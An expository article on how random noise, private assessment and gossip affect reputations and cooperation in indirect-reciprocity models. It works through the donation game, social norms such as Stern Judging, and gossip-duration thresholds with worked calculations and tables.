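# Noise and Bias in Gossip About Reputations, and Their Effect on Cooperation

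## How reputations support cooperation, and why disagreement undermines it

Indirect reciprocity is cooperation that lasts because people who help others gain a good reputation, and people with a good reputation receive help. It differs from direct reciprocity, in which the same two people meet repeatedly and repay each other. The idea is part of evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread when people copy whoever does well, and it offers one explanation of why strangers help each other. Nobody can watch everyone, so people learn much of what they know about reputations from talk. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022), in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, cite estimates that about two thirds of human conversation concerns social topics. But a listener may mishear, and a speaker may slant the story or invent it, so someone may lose help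 he deserved or receive help he did not.

### The donation game

Theorists usually study reputations with the donation game, in which a donor may pay a cost *c* to give a recipient a larger benefit *b*. Suppose *c* is 1 and *b* is 5. Alice helps Bob, so she loses 1 and he gains 5. Bob never repays her, but Charlie saw what she did, thinks well of her, and helps her when his turn comes, so Alice ends up 4 ahead. Dana refuses to help Bob and keeps her 1, but Charlie saw that too and refuses to help her, so she misses out on the 5.

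Most models set three strategies against one another. Players of ALLC always cooperate. Players of ALLD always defect, which here means that they refuse everyone. Discriminators (DISC) help those they consider good and refuse those they consider bad. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, write the payoffs of all three in terms of reputation. Take a large population of discriminators in which a share *r* of the others thinks well of any given person, and let each person play once as donor and once as recipient. Leaving aside slips in carrying out an intention, a discriminator earns *br* − *cr*. A lone defector of whom a share *r*_D thinks well earns *br*_D and pays nothing. Discriminators therefore do better only if

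*b*(*r* − *r*_D) > *cr*.

When information is perfect and everyone shares it, *r* is 1 and *r*_D is 0, so with the numbers above the discriminator earns 4 and the defector earns nothing. Cooperation depends on the gap between these two reputations, so anything that narrows it favours the defector, even if nobody's intentions have changed.

### Four norms

Whether an act earns a good reputation depends on the social norm, the rule an observer uses to judge a donor by the donor's action and, often, the recipient's reputation. Four norms recur in the literature, and *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) defines them as follows.

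| Norm | Donor helps a good person | Donor refuses a good person | Donor helps a bad person | Donor refuses a bad person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Simple Standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |
| Image Scoring | good | bad | good | bad |

Here, a "good person" or "bad person" is someone whom the observer judging them considers good or bad. Much of the trouble described below arises because these judgments depend on the observer.

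The four norms differ only in how observers judge a donor who meets a bad person. Under Image Scoring, observers ignore the recipient's reputation. This makes the norm simple but weak, because a discriminator who refuses to help a known defector looks like a defector. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* reports that later theorists found Image Scoring does not stabilise cooperation once players sometimes fail to give help they intended to give. Under Shunning, observers condemn any donor who meets a bad person, whatever the donor does. Under Simple Standing they excuse anything done to a bad person, and under Stern Judging they insist that the donor refuse to help. According to Murase and Hilbe, only Simple Standing and Stern Judging among these four make cooperation stable when everyone holds the same opinions. A strategy is stable if, once it is common, a few players using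 another one cannot displace it.

### Four faults

Four things can go wrong between an act and the resulting reputation. An action may fail, as when Alice tries to help but can't. An observer may misjudge an action (an assessment error). A report may become garbled as people pass it on. A speaker may also distort a report on purpose, for example out of malice or to favour a friend.

Failed actions and assessment errors occur before any gossip, while garbled reports and deliberate distortions occur in the gossip itself. These two faults of gossip can look alike in a mathematical model, and Kawakatsu and colleagues combine them into one quantity, transmission noise, which is the chance that a view reverses when it passes from one person to the next. This quantity ignores the speaker's motive, which matters a good deal for understanding when people will lie and whether a listener should believe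 them. False gossip, by contrast, is a report that the speaker knows to be untrue.

Modellers use "assessment error" to mean different things. In some models, an observer mistakes help for refusal or refusal for help. In others, she sees the act correctly but assigns the donor the wrong reputation. The difference doesn't matter under Stern Judging, where mistaking the act always reverses the assessment, but it does under Simple Standing, where an observer who thinks the recipient is bad will approve of the donor whichever act she thinks she saw. An observer may also miss the event and keep an outdated opinion. Kim and Murase (2025) examine gaps of this kind in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*.

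### Public and private assessment

Early theorists mostly assumed public assessment, under which everyone holds the same view of any given person, as if a single observer watched each encounter and told the whole population what to think. The observer may make mistakes, but everyone shares them, so no one acts on an opinion that others do not hold. A failed action does limited harm under this assumption, because everyone lowers their opinion of the donor and knows that everyone else has too.

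Under private assessment, each person keeps her own list of who is good and who is bad. In the doctoral thesis *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information*, Schmid (2021) gives three ways in which two observers with the same norm can come to disagree about a donor: they already disagreed about the people involved, one of them missed the encounter, or one of them misperceived it. Theorists record these opinions in an image matrix, a table with a row for each person who judges and a column for each person judged. Under public assessment all the entries in a column are the same, so a population of 50 has only 50 separate entries to track, but under private assessment they can differ, so there are 2,500.

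Agreement is the probability that two randomly chosen observers hold the same view of a third person. Murase and Hilbe use a related measure, the probability that Charlie thinks Bob is good given that Alice does. This probability is 1 under public assessment. If opinions are statistically independent, knowing Alice's opinion doesn't help predict Charlie's, and the probability is no higher than the overall share of good opinions.

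### How one disagreement spreads

Suppose Alice, Bob, Charlie and Dana all follow Stern Judging, and each thinks everyone is good, except that Alice has misread something Bob did and thinks he is bad. When Alice is the donor and Bob the recipient, she refuses to help him and believes she has acted correctly. Charlie, Dana and Bob all think Bob is good, so they see Alice refuse a good person and judge her to be bad.

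Next, Charlie is the donor and Alice the recipient. Charlie thinks Alice is bad and refuses to help her, and Bob and Dana approve. Alice still thinks she is good, so in her view Charlie has refused a good person, and she marks him as bad. The image matrix now looks like this.

| Judge | Alice | Bob | Charlie | Dana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | good | bad | bad | good |
| Bob | bad | good | good | good |
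| Charlie | bad | good | good | good |
| Dana | bad | good | good | good |

Nobody has made a mistake since the first misreading, and all four people have applied the same norm, but two deserving people have gone without help. There are twelve ways to choose one of the four and two others to judge that person. The two judges agreed in ten of these cases at the start and agree in eight now. Helping can also spread disagreement. If Dana had helped Bob, Alice would have thought worse of her for helping someone Alice considers bad.

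The disagreement can also end. If Bob had had an early chance to help Charlie, Alice would have seen him help a good person and judged him good again. Schmid calculates how often this happens if everyone sees every encounter and no further errors occur. Under Stern Judging, a population of *N* people recovers from a single disagreement with probability 1 − 1/*N*. Otherwise it splits permanently between one person and everyone else, with each side thinking the other bad. In a population of 50, the risk of a split is only 2%.

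Recovery under Stern Judging is slow, however, taking *N*(*H* − 1) encounters on average, where *H* = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*. For 50 people, that is about 175 encounters. Under Simple Standing, recovery is certain and takes roughly 50 encounters, because anyone who helps regains a good reputation at once, whoever receives the help. In practice, new errors keep occurring. If 50 people each see 90% of encounters and misread 5% of those they see, they make more than two new misreadings per encounter on average. Close to 400 would accumulate in the time a population under Stern Judging needs to recover from the first.

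### The leading eight under private, noisy information

Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched exhaustively for norms that sustain cooperation and keep defectors out under public assessment, and found eight, now called the leading eight. They include Stern Judging and Simple Standing, and the others also take account of the donor's own previous reputation. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) tests the same eight norms under harder conditions. Schmid's thesis reprints the study with its proofs and the numbers cited below.

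In each round of the simulations, the computer drew a donor and a recipient at random. These two always learned what the donor had done, and every other player learned it with probability 0.9. Anyone who learned of the act misperceived it with probability 0.05, independently of the other players. The players then updated their private opinions without talking to each other.

The team first held strategies fixed in populations of 90, split equally among followers of one norm, ALLC players and ALLD players, and recorded the opinions the norm's followers formed of the others over two million rounds. It then let strategies compete in populations of 50, with a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1. Players occasionally compared their payoff with that of a randomly chosen role model, and were more likely to copy the role model's strategy the better the role model had done. Very rarely, a player switched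 to a random strategy.

| Norm | Followers' good opinions of one another | Followers' good opinions of defectors | Share of the norm in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (no common name) | 88.4% | 7.5% | 30.0% |
| Consistent Standing (L2) | 56.8% | 10.1% | 89.1% |
| Simple Standing (L3) | 89.8% | 30.8% | 0.5% |
| L4 (no common name) | 87.4% | 30.9% | 0.1% |
| L5 (no common name) | 65.4% | 42.3% | 0.5% |
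| Stern Judging (L6) | 50.0% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| Staying (L7) | 86.4% | 5.0% | 24.4% |
| Judging (L8) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% |

The norms fail for different reasons. Followers of Simple Standing, L4, L5 and Stern Judging approve of a bad donor who refuses to help a bad recipient, so defectors can gain good reputations by refusing to help one another. This becomes easier as defectors become more common, and once defection has taken over, these norms almost never return. Followers of Judging end up thinking everyone is bad, and they can compete with defectors only because they behave the same way.

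L1 and Staying do separate friends from defectors, but they lose ground when unconditional cooperators drift in and defectors exploit those cooperators. The norm must then start again from a population of defectors. Consistent Standing is the only norm that beats both rivals most of the time, but its followers think well of one another little more than half the time, and the cooperation rate rarely exceeds 65%.

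The test was mild in some respects, since each norm faced only ALLC and ALLD. Consistent Standing can keep both out when the benefit is between 1.5 and 5 times the cost, but Schmid found that a norm differing from it in a single entry can invade over that range. This norm assigns a bad reputation to a good donor who refuses to help a bad recipient. However, the results are less negative when players try random strategies more often. L1, Consistent Standing and Staying can then coexist with unconditional cooperators and sustain cooperation for long periods. Full cooperation did not return in either case.

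### Why agreement falls to one half

The figures for Stern Judging are close to one half, and a short calculation explains why. If we ignore errors for now, an observer approves of a discriminating donor exactly when they hold the same view of the recipient. If both think him good, the observer sees deserved help; if both think him bad, she sees a deserved refusal; if they disagree, she sees an offence. The share of good opinions, *r*, must therefore equal the level of agreement. When observers form their opinions independently, agreement is *r*² + (1 − *r*)², which equals *r* only at *r* = 1 and *r* = 1/2.

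Now let errors reverse a verdict with some small probability *e*. The condition becomes

*r* − 1/2 = 2(1 − 2*e*)(*r* − 1/2)².

One solution is still *r* = 1/2, but the other has moved from 1 to above 1, which is impossible for a share of a population. Any error, however rare, therefore leaves *r* = 1/2 as the only equilibrium. At that equilibrium, two observers who follow Stern Judging and never talk agree about a third person half the time, no more often than by chance. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki similarly find that when everyone watches the same encounters, about half the population thinks well of each person, whatever the error rates.

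Without gossip, a lone defector under Stern Judging has a good reputation with half the population, just as a discriminator does. With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, the defector earns 2.5, while the discriminator earns 2 because helping costs her 0.5. Raising the benefit does not close this gap, because it raises both payoffs equally. Kawakatsu and colleagues find that universal defection is the only stable outcome under Stern Judging without gossip, whatever the benefit and cost. Under public assessment, however, Stern Judging yields the most cooperation of the three norms they study.

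Stern Judging is an extreme case, but Murase and Hilbe prove more generally that when opinions are statistically independent, no norm that makes help conditional on reputation can keep out every rival strategy. When Alice decides whether to help Bob, she would like to treat him as Charlie thinks he deserves, since Charlie may later be the one to help her. But if her own opinion of Bob gives her no information about Charlie's, she gains nothing by acting on it. She does at least as well by always helping or always refusing, depending on whether a good reputation would bring her more than she gives up by helping.

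In direct reciprocity, occasionally helping someone who has just refused you restores cooperation after a mistake. Schmid found that similar forgiveness reduced cooperation under all of the leading eight norms. Observers who occasionally give a good reputation to someone who has not earned it do so privately and at different moments, which creates new disagreements. Cooperation held up better when players kept a running score for each person and called anyone above a threshold good. A single misreading then seldom changed the overall judgement, and four of the eight norms supported high cooperation even with considerable noise.

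The players in all these simulations formed their opinions alone. IST Austria's *No cooperation without open communication* (2018), the press release for the study by Hilbe and colleagues, mentions early numerical evidence that communication reduces errors and increases cooperation. But people who talk can also pass on mistakes and lies, and researchers disagree about how this affects cooperation. One view is that gossip sustains cooperation by creating agreement, so it can help even when some of it is wrong. Another is that false reports destroy the value of gossip, because people have no reason to behave well once their reputations stop reflecting their conduct. A third view is that distortion is itself a strategy, which has to be explained by what speakers stand to gain and how listeners can protect themselves.

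## The case that gossip sustains cooperation by creating agreement

If cooperation fails because observers disagree, gossip might restore it by bringing their opinions into agreement, even if nobody becomes better informed. Theorists long assumed public assessment, in which everyone shares the same opinion of a person, and supposed that rapid gossip would produce it, but they did not work out how. In a 2024 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Kawakatsu and colleagues modelled gossip explicitly and calculated how much of it a population needs to sustain cooperation. In their basic model, people pass on their opinions faithfully, so a listener always adopts the speaker's real opinion.

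### From play to imitation

In each cycle of the model, everyone first plays the donation game with everyone else, and discriminators consult their own opinion of each recipient. An attempt to help fails with probability *u*_e.

Each person then judges every donor privately. To judge Charlie, Alice looks at one of his encounters, picked at random, and applies the norm using her own opinion of the recipient. With probability *u*_a she records the opposite of the correct verdict. Dana does the same, but she usually looks at a different encounter. Their opinions of Charlie are therefore statistically independent before they start talking.

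Gossip comes next, and discriminators act on the opinions they hold when it ends. Play, judgement and gossip repeat until the average reputation of each strategy settles. People change strategies only after that, by imitation, so strategies that earn more than the average spread and those that earn less decline. Theorists usually separate the two processes this way, reasoning that people revise their opinions of others faster than they change their own behaviour.

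### Opinions that spread like gene variants

In each round of gossip, and for each person under discussion, everyone picks a member of the population at random and adopts that member's opinion. People don't weigh what they hear against what they saw, and a correct opinion is no more likely to spread than a mistaken one.

This is the Wright-Fisher process, a standard model in population genetics. Geneticists use it to study a gene that comes in two variants, neither of which helps or harms its carrier. Each member of a new generation inherits its variant from a randomly chosen parent, so the variants become more or less common by chance alone. In the gossip model, "Bob is good" and "Bob is bad" are the two variants, a round of gossip is a generation, and the person whose opinion Alice copies is the parent. Kawakatsu and colleagues run a separate process for each person being discussed.

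Suppose that 60 people in a population of 100 think Bob is good. After the next round of gossip, each person thinks so with probability 0.6, so the expected number is still 60, although the actual number may be 55 or 66. The average reputation therefore stays the same, for Bob and for everyone else. But the number keeps changing at random until it reaches 0 or 100, where it stays because nobody is left who holds the other opinion. If gossip went on long enough, there would be a 0.6 probability that everyone thought well of Bob and a 0.4 probability that everyone thought badly of him.

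Gossip of this kind does not make people better informed. If Bob deserves his good reputation, 60% of people are right about him at the start, and on average 60% are right at the end. But by the end they all agree, so either everyone is right about him or no one is.

### How fast disagreement falls

Take any two people, say Alice and Charlie, after one round of gossip in a population of *N*. With probability 1/*N* they copied the same person, in which case they agree. Otherwise they copied two different people, who disagreed as often as any two people did before the round. One round therefore multiplies the probability of disagreement by 1 − 1/*N*. After *T* rounds the factor is

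(1 − 1/*N*)^*T* ≈ exp(−*T*/*N*) = exp(−τ),

where τ, the gossip duration, is the number of rounds divided by the population size. Geneticists know the same result as the loss of heterozygosity, heterozygosity being the chance that two randomly drawn copies of a gene differ.

In Bob's case, two people disagree about 48% of the time before any gossip and about 43% of the time after 12 rounds. Although this change is small, tracing each opinion back, round by round, to the person who first formed it shows that all 100 opinions of Bob now come from the observations of about 14 people.

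The argument works only in a finite population. Gossip reduces disagreement because two people sometimes copy the same source. In an infinite population they never do, so any finite number of rounds of gossip would leave the level of agreement unchanged. Halving disagreement takes 69 rounds among 100 people and 693 among 1,000. Kawakatsu and colleagues therefore treat the population as finite when they calculate the effect of gossip, but as infinite when they calculate how strategies spread. Their long-run results matched simulations of 100 players, who copied opinions one at a time rather than in rounds.

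Murase and Hilbe suggest that cooperative groups may be limited in size because opinions are harder to align in larger groups. They connect this limit with Dunbar's number, a proposed typical size for human social groups.

### Consulting a single source

People may also form a common view by listening to one person. In the second version of the model, one randomly chosen member of the population serves as the source after each round of private judgement. For each person under discussion, everyone else adopts the source's opinion with probability *Q* and otherwise keeps their own.

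Alice and Charlie have both consulted the source about Bob with probability *Q*², and then they must agree. If only one of them did, nothing has changed, because the source formed her opinion independently of theirs. Disagreement therefore falls by the factor 1 − *Q*². Setting this equal to exp(−τ) gives

τ = −ln(1 − *Q*²).

With this conversion, every result about one form of gossip holds for the other. A gossip duration of 0.01, which is one round among 100 people, corresponds to a *Q* of about 0.1, and a duration of 1 to about 0.8. If *Q* is 1, everyone relies on the source and assessment is public.

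Both forms of gossip can produce the same agreement, but consulting a single source takes far less talk. In one round of gossip among 100 people, each person copies someone's opinion of Bob. About ten consultations of a single source would produce as much agreement. Fewer are needed because everyone who consults the source copies the same person, so they also copy the same mistakes.

### From agreement to reputation

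Gossip leaves the average reputation unchanged while people are talking, but it affects how they judge one another afterwards. Under Stern Judging, leaving errors aside, the share of good opinions among discriminators, *r*, still has to equal the level of agreement. Without gossip, two people disagree with probability 2*r*(1 − *r*). With gossip, the condition becomes

*r* = 1 − 2*r*(1 − *r*) exp(−τ).

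One solution is *r* = 1, but for short gossip durations a population does not stay there, since even very rare errors move it away. It settles instead at

*r* = exp(τ)/2.

This is one half without gossip and rises to 1 when τ reaches ln 2, about 0.69. So if errors are rare, discriminators need to remove only half of the initial disagreement to think well of nearly everyone.

A defector refuses everybody, so under Stern Judging only those who think the recipient is bad approve of him. His reputation, *r*_D, is therefore 1 − *r*. Gossip raises discriminators' reputations and lowers defectors'. As people agree more, they misread fewer of each other's justified refusals, so more people are in good standing. A defector then has fewer bad recipients whom he can refuse without blame, so gossip can lower his reputation even when it isn't about him.

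Discriminators do better than a lone defector if *b*(*r* − *r*_D) > *cr*. Substituting the two reputations gives *r* > *b*/(2*b* − *c*), and hence

τ > ln[2*b*/(2*b* − *c*)].

With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, discriminators need a reputation above 5/9 and a gossip duration above 0.105. Unconditional cooperators do not threaten discriminators here, because observers condemn them for helping people with bad reputations. Their own reputation is therefore no better than that of discriminators, and they bear the cost of helping more often.

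### The two stability conditions

Errors make the formula longer without changing the reasoning. Write *k* for the ratio *b*/*c*. Kawakatsu and colleagues show that a population of discriminators using Stern Judging can resist small numbers of ALLC and ALLD players if and only if two conditions hold. The first is

*k* > *k*₀, where *k*₀ = 1/[(1 − 2*u*_a)(1 − *u*_e)].

The second is that the gossip duration exceeds a critical value,

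τ > τ* = ln{[2 − *k*/(*k* − 1/(2(1 − *u*_a)))] × *k*/(*k* − *k*₀)}.

The first condition also applies under public assessment. If the benefit is too small to sustain cooperation when everyone holds the same opinion, no amount of faithful gossip will sustain it. The critical duration grows without limit as *k* falls towards *k*₀. It approaches zero as *k* becomes very large but never reaches it, so some gossip is always necessary.

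The first condition also depends on accuracy. If observers judged no better than chance, *u*_a would be 1/2 and *k*₀ would be infinite. Defectors would then win even if people agreed perfectly about everyone, because a good reputation would not depend on conduct. The case for agreement therefore assumes that people keep watching each other and usually judge correctly.

### A worked case

If the benefit is 5 times the cost and both error rates are 0.02, then *k*₀ is 1/(0.96 × 0.98), or about 1.063, and the first condition holds easily.

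For the second condition, 1/(2(1 − *u*_a)) is 1/1.96, or 0.510. The first bracket is then 2 − 5/4.490 = 0.886, and the other factor is 5/(5 − 1.063) = 1.270. Their product is 1.126, and its natural logarithm, 0.118, is the critical gossip duration. Among 100 people, this is about 12 rounds of gossip between observations. If people rely on a single source instead, *Q* must be at least √(1 − exp(−0.118)), or about 0.33, so each person must adopt the source's view of at least roughly a third of the population.

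The equations also give the reputations and payoffs for longer or shorter periods of gossip. In this table, the cost is 1, the benefit is 5, and everyone except one defector is a discriminator.

| Gossip duration τ | Rounds among 100 people | Agreement | Discriminator's reputation | Defector's reputation | Discriminator's payoff | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.96 | 2.45 |
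| 0.118 | 12 | 56% | 56% | 45% | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 72% | 70% | 30% | 2.76 | 1.49 |
| 1 | 100 | 93% | 90% | 12% | 3.53 | 0.56 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 100% | 96% | 6% | 3.77 | 0.28 |

Discriminators need surprisingly little agreement to do as well as defectors. At the critical duration, two people agree about a third person only 56% of the time, compared with 50% when they never talk. But the population is still not very cooperative at that point, and discriminators refuse each other nearly half the time. After 40 rounds, people still go without help about three times in ten, and it takes about 100 rounds before discriminators help each other in nearly nine encounters out of ten.

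In each of the twelve rounds, every person copies an opinion of each member of the population, which adds up to about 1,200 opinions per person between one observation and the next. A population of 1,000 with the same critical duration would need 118 rounds, or 118,000 opinions per person, so a tenfold increase in population means roughly a hundred times as much talk for each member. By comparison, someone in the smaller population who consults a single source adopts about 33 opinions.

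Even past the threshold, cooperation depends on the population's initial mix of strategies, because universal defection is also stable. In an example from Kawakatsu and colleagues with a gossip duration of 0.4, discriminators take over if they are common enough at the start, and otherwise defectors do. In the simulations, populations that started with enough discriminators tended to end with only discriminators. Without gossip, all six runs ended in universal defection.

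### How the threshold moves

A larger benefit lowers the critical duration, τ*, because a small advantage in reputation is then worth more. Errors raise it because they create disagreements that people must resolve through gossip. Kawakatsu and colleagues prove that under Stern Judging, τ* increases with the rates of failed actions and assessment errors. The last column of the following table shows discriminators' reputation at the threshold.

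| Benefit-to-cost ratio | Both error rates | Critical τ | Rounds among 100 people | *Q* | Discriminator's reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.339 | 34 | 0.54 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.118 | 12 | 0.33 | 56% |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.057 | 6 | 0.24 | 53% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.141 | 14 | 0.36 | 56% |

Over this range, the benefit of help affects the amount of gossip more than the error rates do. Raising both error rates from 2% to 5% adds about two rounds of gossip, while cutting the benefit from 5 to 2 nearly triples the amount.

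Murase and Hilbe derived the same critical duration from their general theory of correlated opinions. They also showed that, above this threshold, discriminators can resist players with any other rule for deciding whom to help, not just ALLC and ALLD. This includes rules that leave the decision partly to chance. The result assumes that these rivals still judge others by the prevailing norm. Murase and Hilbe leave open whether players who judge by a different norm could invade.

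### Why the norm matters

The case for gossip is strongest under Stern Judging, where private opinions are no better than coin tosses without it. People need gossip much less under Simple Standing. With both error rates at 0.02 and no gossip, the equations give discriminators an average reputation of 83%, and a few defectors cannot invade if the benefit is more than about 1.3 times the cost. Unconditional cooperators can invade, but they may settle into a stable mixture with discriminators, so cooperation continues. These results assume that defectors are rare. In the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, where defectors could become common, Simple Standing almost disappeared.

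Shunning requires the most gossip of the three norms. With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, discriminators need a gossip duration of about 0.214 to keep out defectors, or 21 rounds among 100 people. At that point, the average discriminator thinks well of only 2.5% of other discriminators, and even unlimited gossip raises that share to only 34%. Defectors stay out because their reputations are even worse, but people rarely help one another. Under this norm, if the benefit is more than about 2.25 times the cost, a small increase in assessment errors lowers the amount of gossip needed to keep defectors out, probably because a mistaken assessment is one of the few ways to recover a good reputation.

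Under Image Scoring, gossip does not affect whether discriminators can persist, because an observer's judgment of a donor does not depend on whether the two agree about the recipient.

### Who talks, and to whom

The assumption that people pass gossip on accurately is a simplification, and Kawakatsu and colleagues find that random errors make cooperation harder to sustain. Two other assumptions in their model contribute as much to agreement as accurate transmission does.

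These models assume, first, that everyone can talk to everyone, so opinions of each person converge on one view. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) relaxes this assumption by dividing the population into equally large gossip groups. Members of a group share the same opinions of everyone, but each group forms its opinions separately. With a benefit of 2, a cost of 1 and error rates of 0.02, average reputations fall quickly as the number of groups rises. Cooperation can then give way to defection under Stern Judging or Shunning, but it remains stable under Simple Standing with any number of groups. As the number of groups becomes very large, the model approaches private assessment.

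The calculation above also applies to these groups. Two randomly chosen people belong to the same group with probability 1/*K*, so *K* groups leave a fraction 1 − 1/*K* of the original disagreement. At this benefit and cost, Stern Judging tolerates a remaining fraction of at most exp(−0.339), or 0.71. It therefore tolerates three groups but not four, even though the members of each group agree perfectly. It can tolerate more groups if people deal mainly with members of their own group, because donors and observers then share a view more often.

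Kawakatsu and colleagues also assume that everyone is equally willing to gossip and that this willingness never changes. Gossiping doesn't lower anyone's payoff, and nobody can gain by staying silent or by choosing what to repeat. The team points to earlier work by Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin on empathetic judgement, in which an observer judges a donor by the donor's own opinion of the recipient. Empathetic judgement can evolve under some conditions, and the probability of using it has the same mathematical role as *Q*², so the team infers that consulting a single source can evolve under the same conditions. They have no corresponding result for gossip between peers, and they leave open whether people who could choose would gossip often enough and truthfully enough to sustain cooperation.

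## What happens when reports are garbled at random

When people pass on opinions accurately, gossip makes their views more alike without changing average reputations. But listeners make mistakes. Alice might tell Charlie that Bob is good, but Charlie comes away thinking that Bob is bad and tells Dana so. Kawakatsu and colleagues add such errors to their copying model. They find that random errors usually make cooperation harder to sustain, and that a population may have to gossip for longer to compensate. However, errors accumulate with every retelling, so the longer people gossip, the less their opinions reflect what anyone originally saw.

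### Adding errors to the copying model

As before, people copy the opinions of randomly chosen members of the population in each round. Now, however, a listener who hears "good" believes "bad" with probability *u*, and one who hears "bad" believes "good" with probability *v*. Geneticists call the same process mutation. The noise is unbiased if *u* and *v* are equal.

Kawakatsu and colleagues work with the scaled rates μ = *Nu* and ν = *Nv*, where *N* is the size of the population. Each round of gossip removes a fraction 1/*N* of the existing disagreement, while errors remove a fraction *u* + *v* of the information about Bob in people's opinions. The ratio of the second fraction to the first is *N*(*u* + *v*), or μ + ν. If this ratio is well below 1, people come to agree long before errors have removed much of the information. If it is well above 1, most of the information is lost before they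 agree.

### The average reputation drifts

Suppose a share *r* of the population thinks well of Bob. After one round, the expected share is

*r*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *r*)*v*.

The first part comes from people who heard "good" and understood it, and the second from people who heard "bad" and got it wrong. The share stays the same only at

*m* = *v*/(*u* + *v*) = ν/(μ + ν),

where the two kinds of error cancel out. Each round multiplies the distance between Bob's reputation and *m* by 1 − *u* − *v*. After *T* rounds the factor is (1 − *u* − *v*)^*T*, which is close to exp(−(μ + ν)τ) when errors are rare. The expected share who think well of Bob is then

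*M* = *m* + (*r* − *m*) exp(−(μ + ν)τ).

Bob's conduct enters this formula only through *r*, and the weight on *r* shrinks as gossip continues. In the end his reputation is *m*, which depends only on the errors and is one half when the noise is unbiased.

Take a population of 100 in which *u* and *v* are both 0.0025, so that one retelling in 400 goes wrong. Then μ + ν is 0.5. If 90% of people think well of Bob at the start, after 100 rounds (τ = 1) the expected share is

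0.5 + 0.4 × exp(−0.5) = 0.74.

Such rare errors do so much damage because each opinion has passed through 100 retellings by the end. About one opinion in five has by then been reversed an odd number of times, so it contradicts the observation it came from.

The probabilities of reversal are exactly the same if, in a fraction *u* + *v* of retellings, the listener ignores the speaker and tosses a coin that lands on "good" with probability *m*. In the example, a listener tosses a fair coin once in 200 retellings. After 100 rounds, about 61% of opinions still go back to something a person observed, and the other 39% to a coin toss.

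### How much people still agree

The average doesn't tell us whether people agree. For that we need the variance of the share who think well of Bob, which measures how far this share would vary if the same population gossiped about him many times from the same starting point. When the variance is large, most runs end with nearly everyone on one side. Write θ for the total noise, μ + ν. Kawakatsu and colleagues take the variance from population genetics. It equals *A* + *B* − *C*, where

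*A* = *m*(1 − *m*) [1 − exp(−(2θ + 1)τ)] / (1 + 2θ),

*B* = (1 − 2*m*)(*r* − *m*) exp(−θτ) [1 − exp(−(θ + 1)τ)] / (1 + θ),

*C* = (*r* − *m*)² exp(−2θτ) [1 − exp(−τ)].

*A* is the variance for a person whose reputation starts at *m*. Copying pushes the population towards one view or the other, but errors pull it back towards *m*, so *A* rises to a limit that is lower when there is more noise.

*B* and *C* correct for a reputation that starts at a different point from the one in *A*. With unbiased noise, *A* describes someone on whom opinion is evenly split. Opinion of any other person starts closer to unanimity, so there is less disagreement for random copying to act on, and *C* subtracts the difference. *B* is zero when noise is unbiased. It matters only when *m* is not one half, because moving away from *m* then brings opinion closer to an even split in one direction and further from it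 in the other. Both corrections contain exp(−θτ) or its square, so they fade as the starting reputation loses its influence.

Two randomly chosen people disagree about Bob with probability

2[*M*(1 − *M*) − variance].

In the example, the variance is 0.071 and the probability of disagreement is 24%, compared with 18% before anyone gossiped and 7% if the gossip had been faithful. A hundred rounds of slightly noisy gossip therefore leave people disagreeing more about Bob than if they had said nothing, because 90% of them already agreed and the errors moved opinion towards an even split. If opinion had been evenly divided at the start, gossip of the same quality would have reduced disagreement from 50% to 28%.

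If gossip goes on long enough, *M* becomes *m* and the variance becomes *m*(1 − *m*)/(1 + 2θ). Substituting these gives the long-run disagreement,

2*m*(1 − *m*) × 2θ/(1 + 2θ).

The same result follows from tracing two people's opinions backwards, round by round. In each round, the two lines of descent meet in a single speaker with probability 1/*N*, and a coin toss interrupts one of them with probability close to 2(*u* + *v*). If the lines meet first, the two people agree. If a coin toss comes first, which has probability 2θ/(1 + 2θ), their opinions are independent and differ with probability 2*m*(1 − *m*).

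For unbiased noise the formula simplifies to θ/(1 + 2θ). Long-run disagreement is 25% when θ is 0.5 and about 44% when θ is 3.5, close to the 50% that independent coin tosses would produce. Even in the less noisy case, where people agree three times in four, their agreement comes from copying the same mistake and is unrelated to what Bob did.

### What unbiased noise does to cooperation

Kawakatsu and colleagues find that under Stern Judging, the critical gossip duration, which is how long a population must gossip to stabilise cooperation, rises with the amount of unbiased noise. Noise lowers agreement, so people misread more of one another's justified refusals and discriminators' reputations fall. SciTechDaily reports the same conclusion from the version published in May 2024.

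When gossip is endless and faithful, cooperation requires only that the benefit-to-cost ratio *k* exceed *k*₀, as it does under public assessment. *k*₀ is about 1.06 when both other error rates are 0.02. Kawakatsu and colleagues find that noise raises the minimum ratio even when gossip is endless, and that more noise raises it further.

Their equations give this minimum in a simple form. After endless unbiased gossip, half the population on average thinks badly of any given recipient, so half of all observers approve when a defector refuses to help. A discriminator's reputation still depends on how often donor and observer agree, and comes to

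*r* = 1/2 + 1/[2*k*₀(1 + 2θ)].

Putting both reputations into the condition *b*(*r* − *r*_D) > *cr* yields

*k* > 1 + *k*₀(1 + 2θ).

The table applies this to a population of 100. The reputations are the ones people assign just after watching one another, before the next period of gossip begins.

| Retellings that go wrong | μ + ν | Long-run disagreement | Discriminator's reputation | Defector's reputation | Minimum *b*/*c* |
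|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 96% | 6% | 1.06 |
| 1 in 400 | 0.5 | 25% | 74% | 50% | 3.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 40% | 59% | 50% | 6.3 |
| 1 in 57 | 3.5 | 44% | 56% | 50% | 9.5 |

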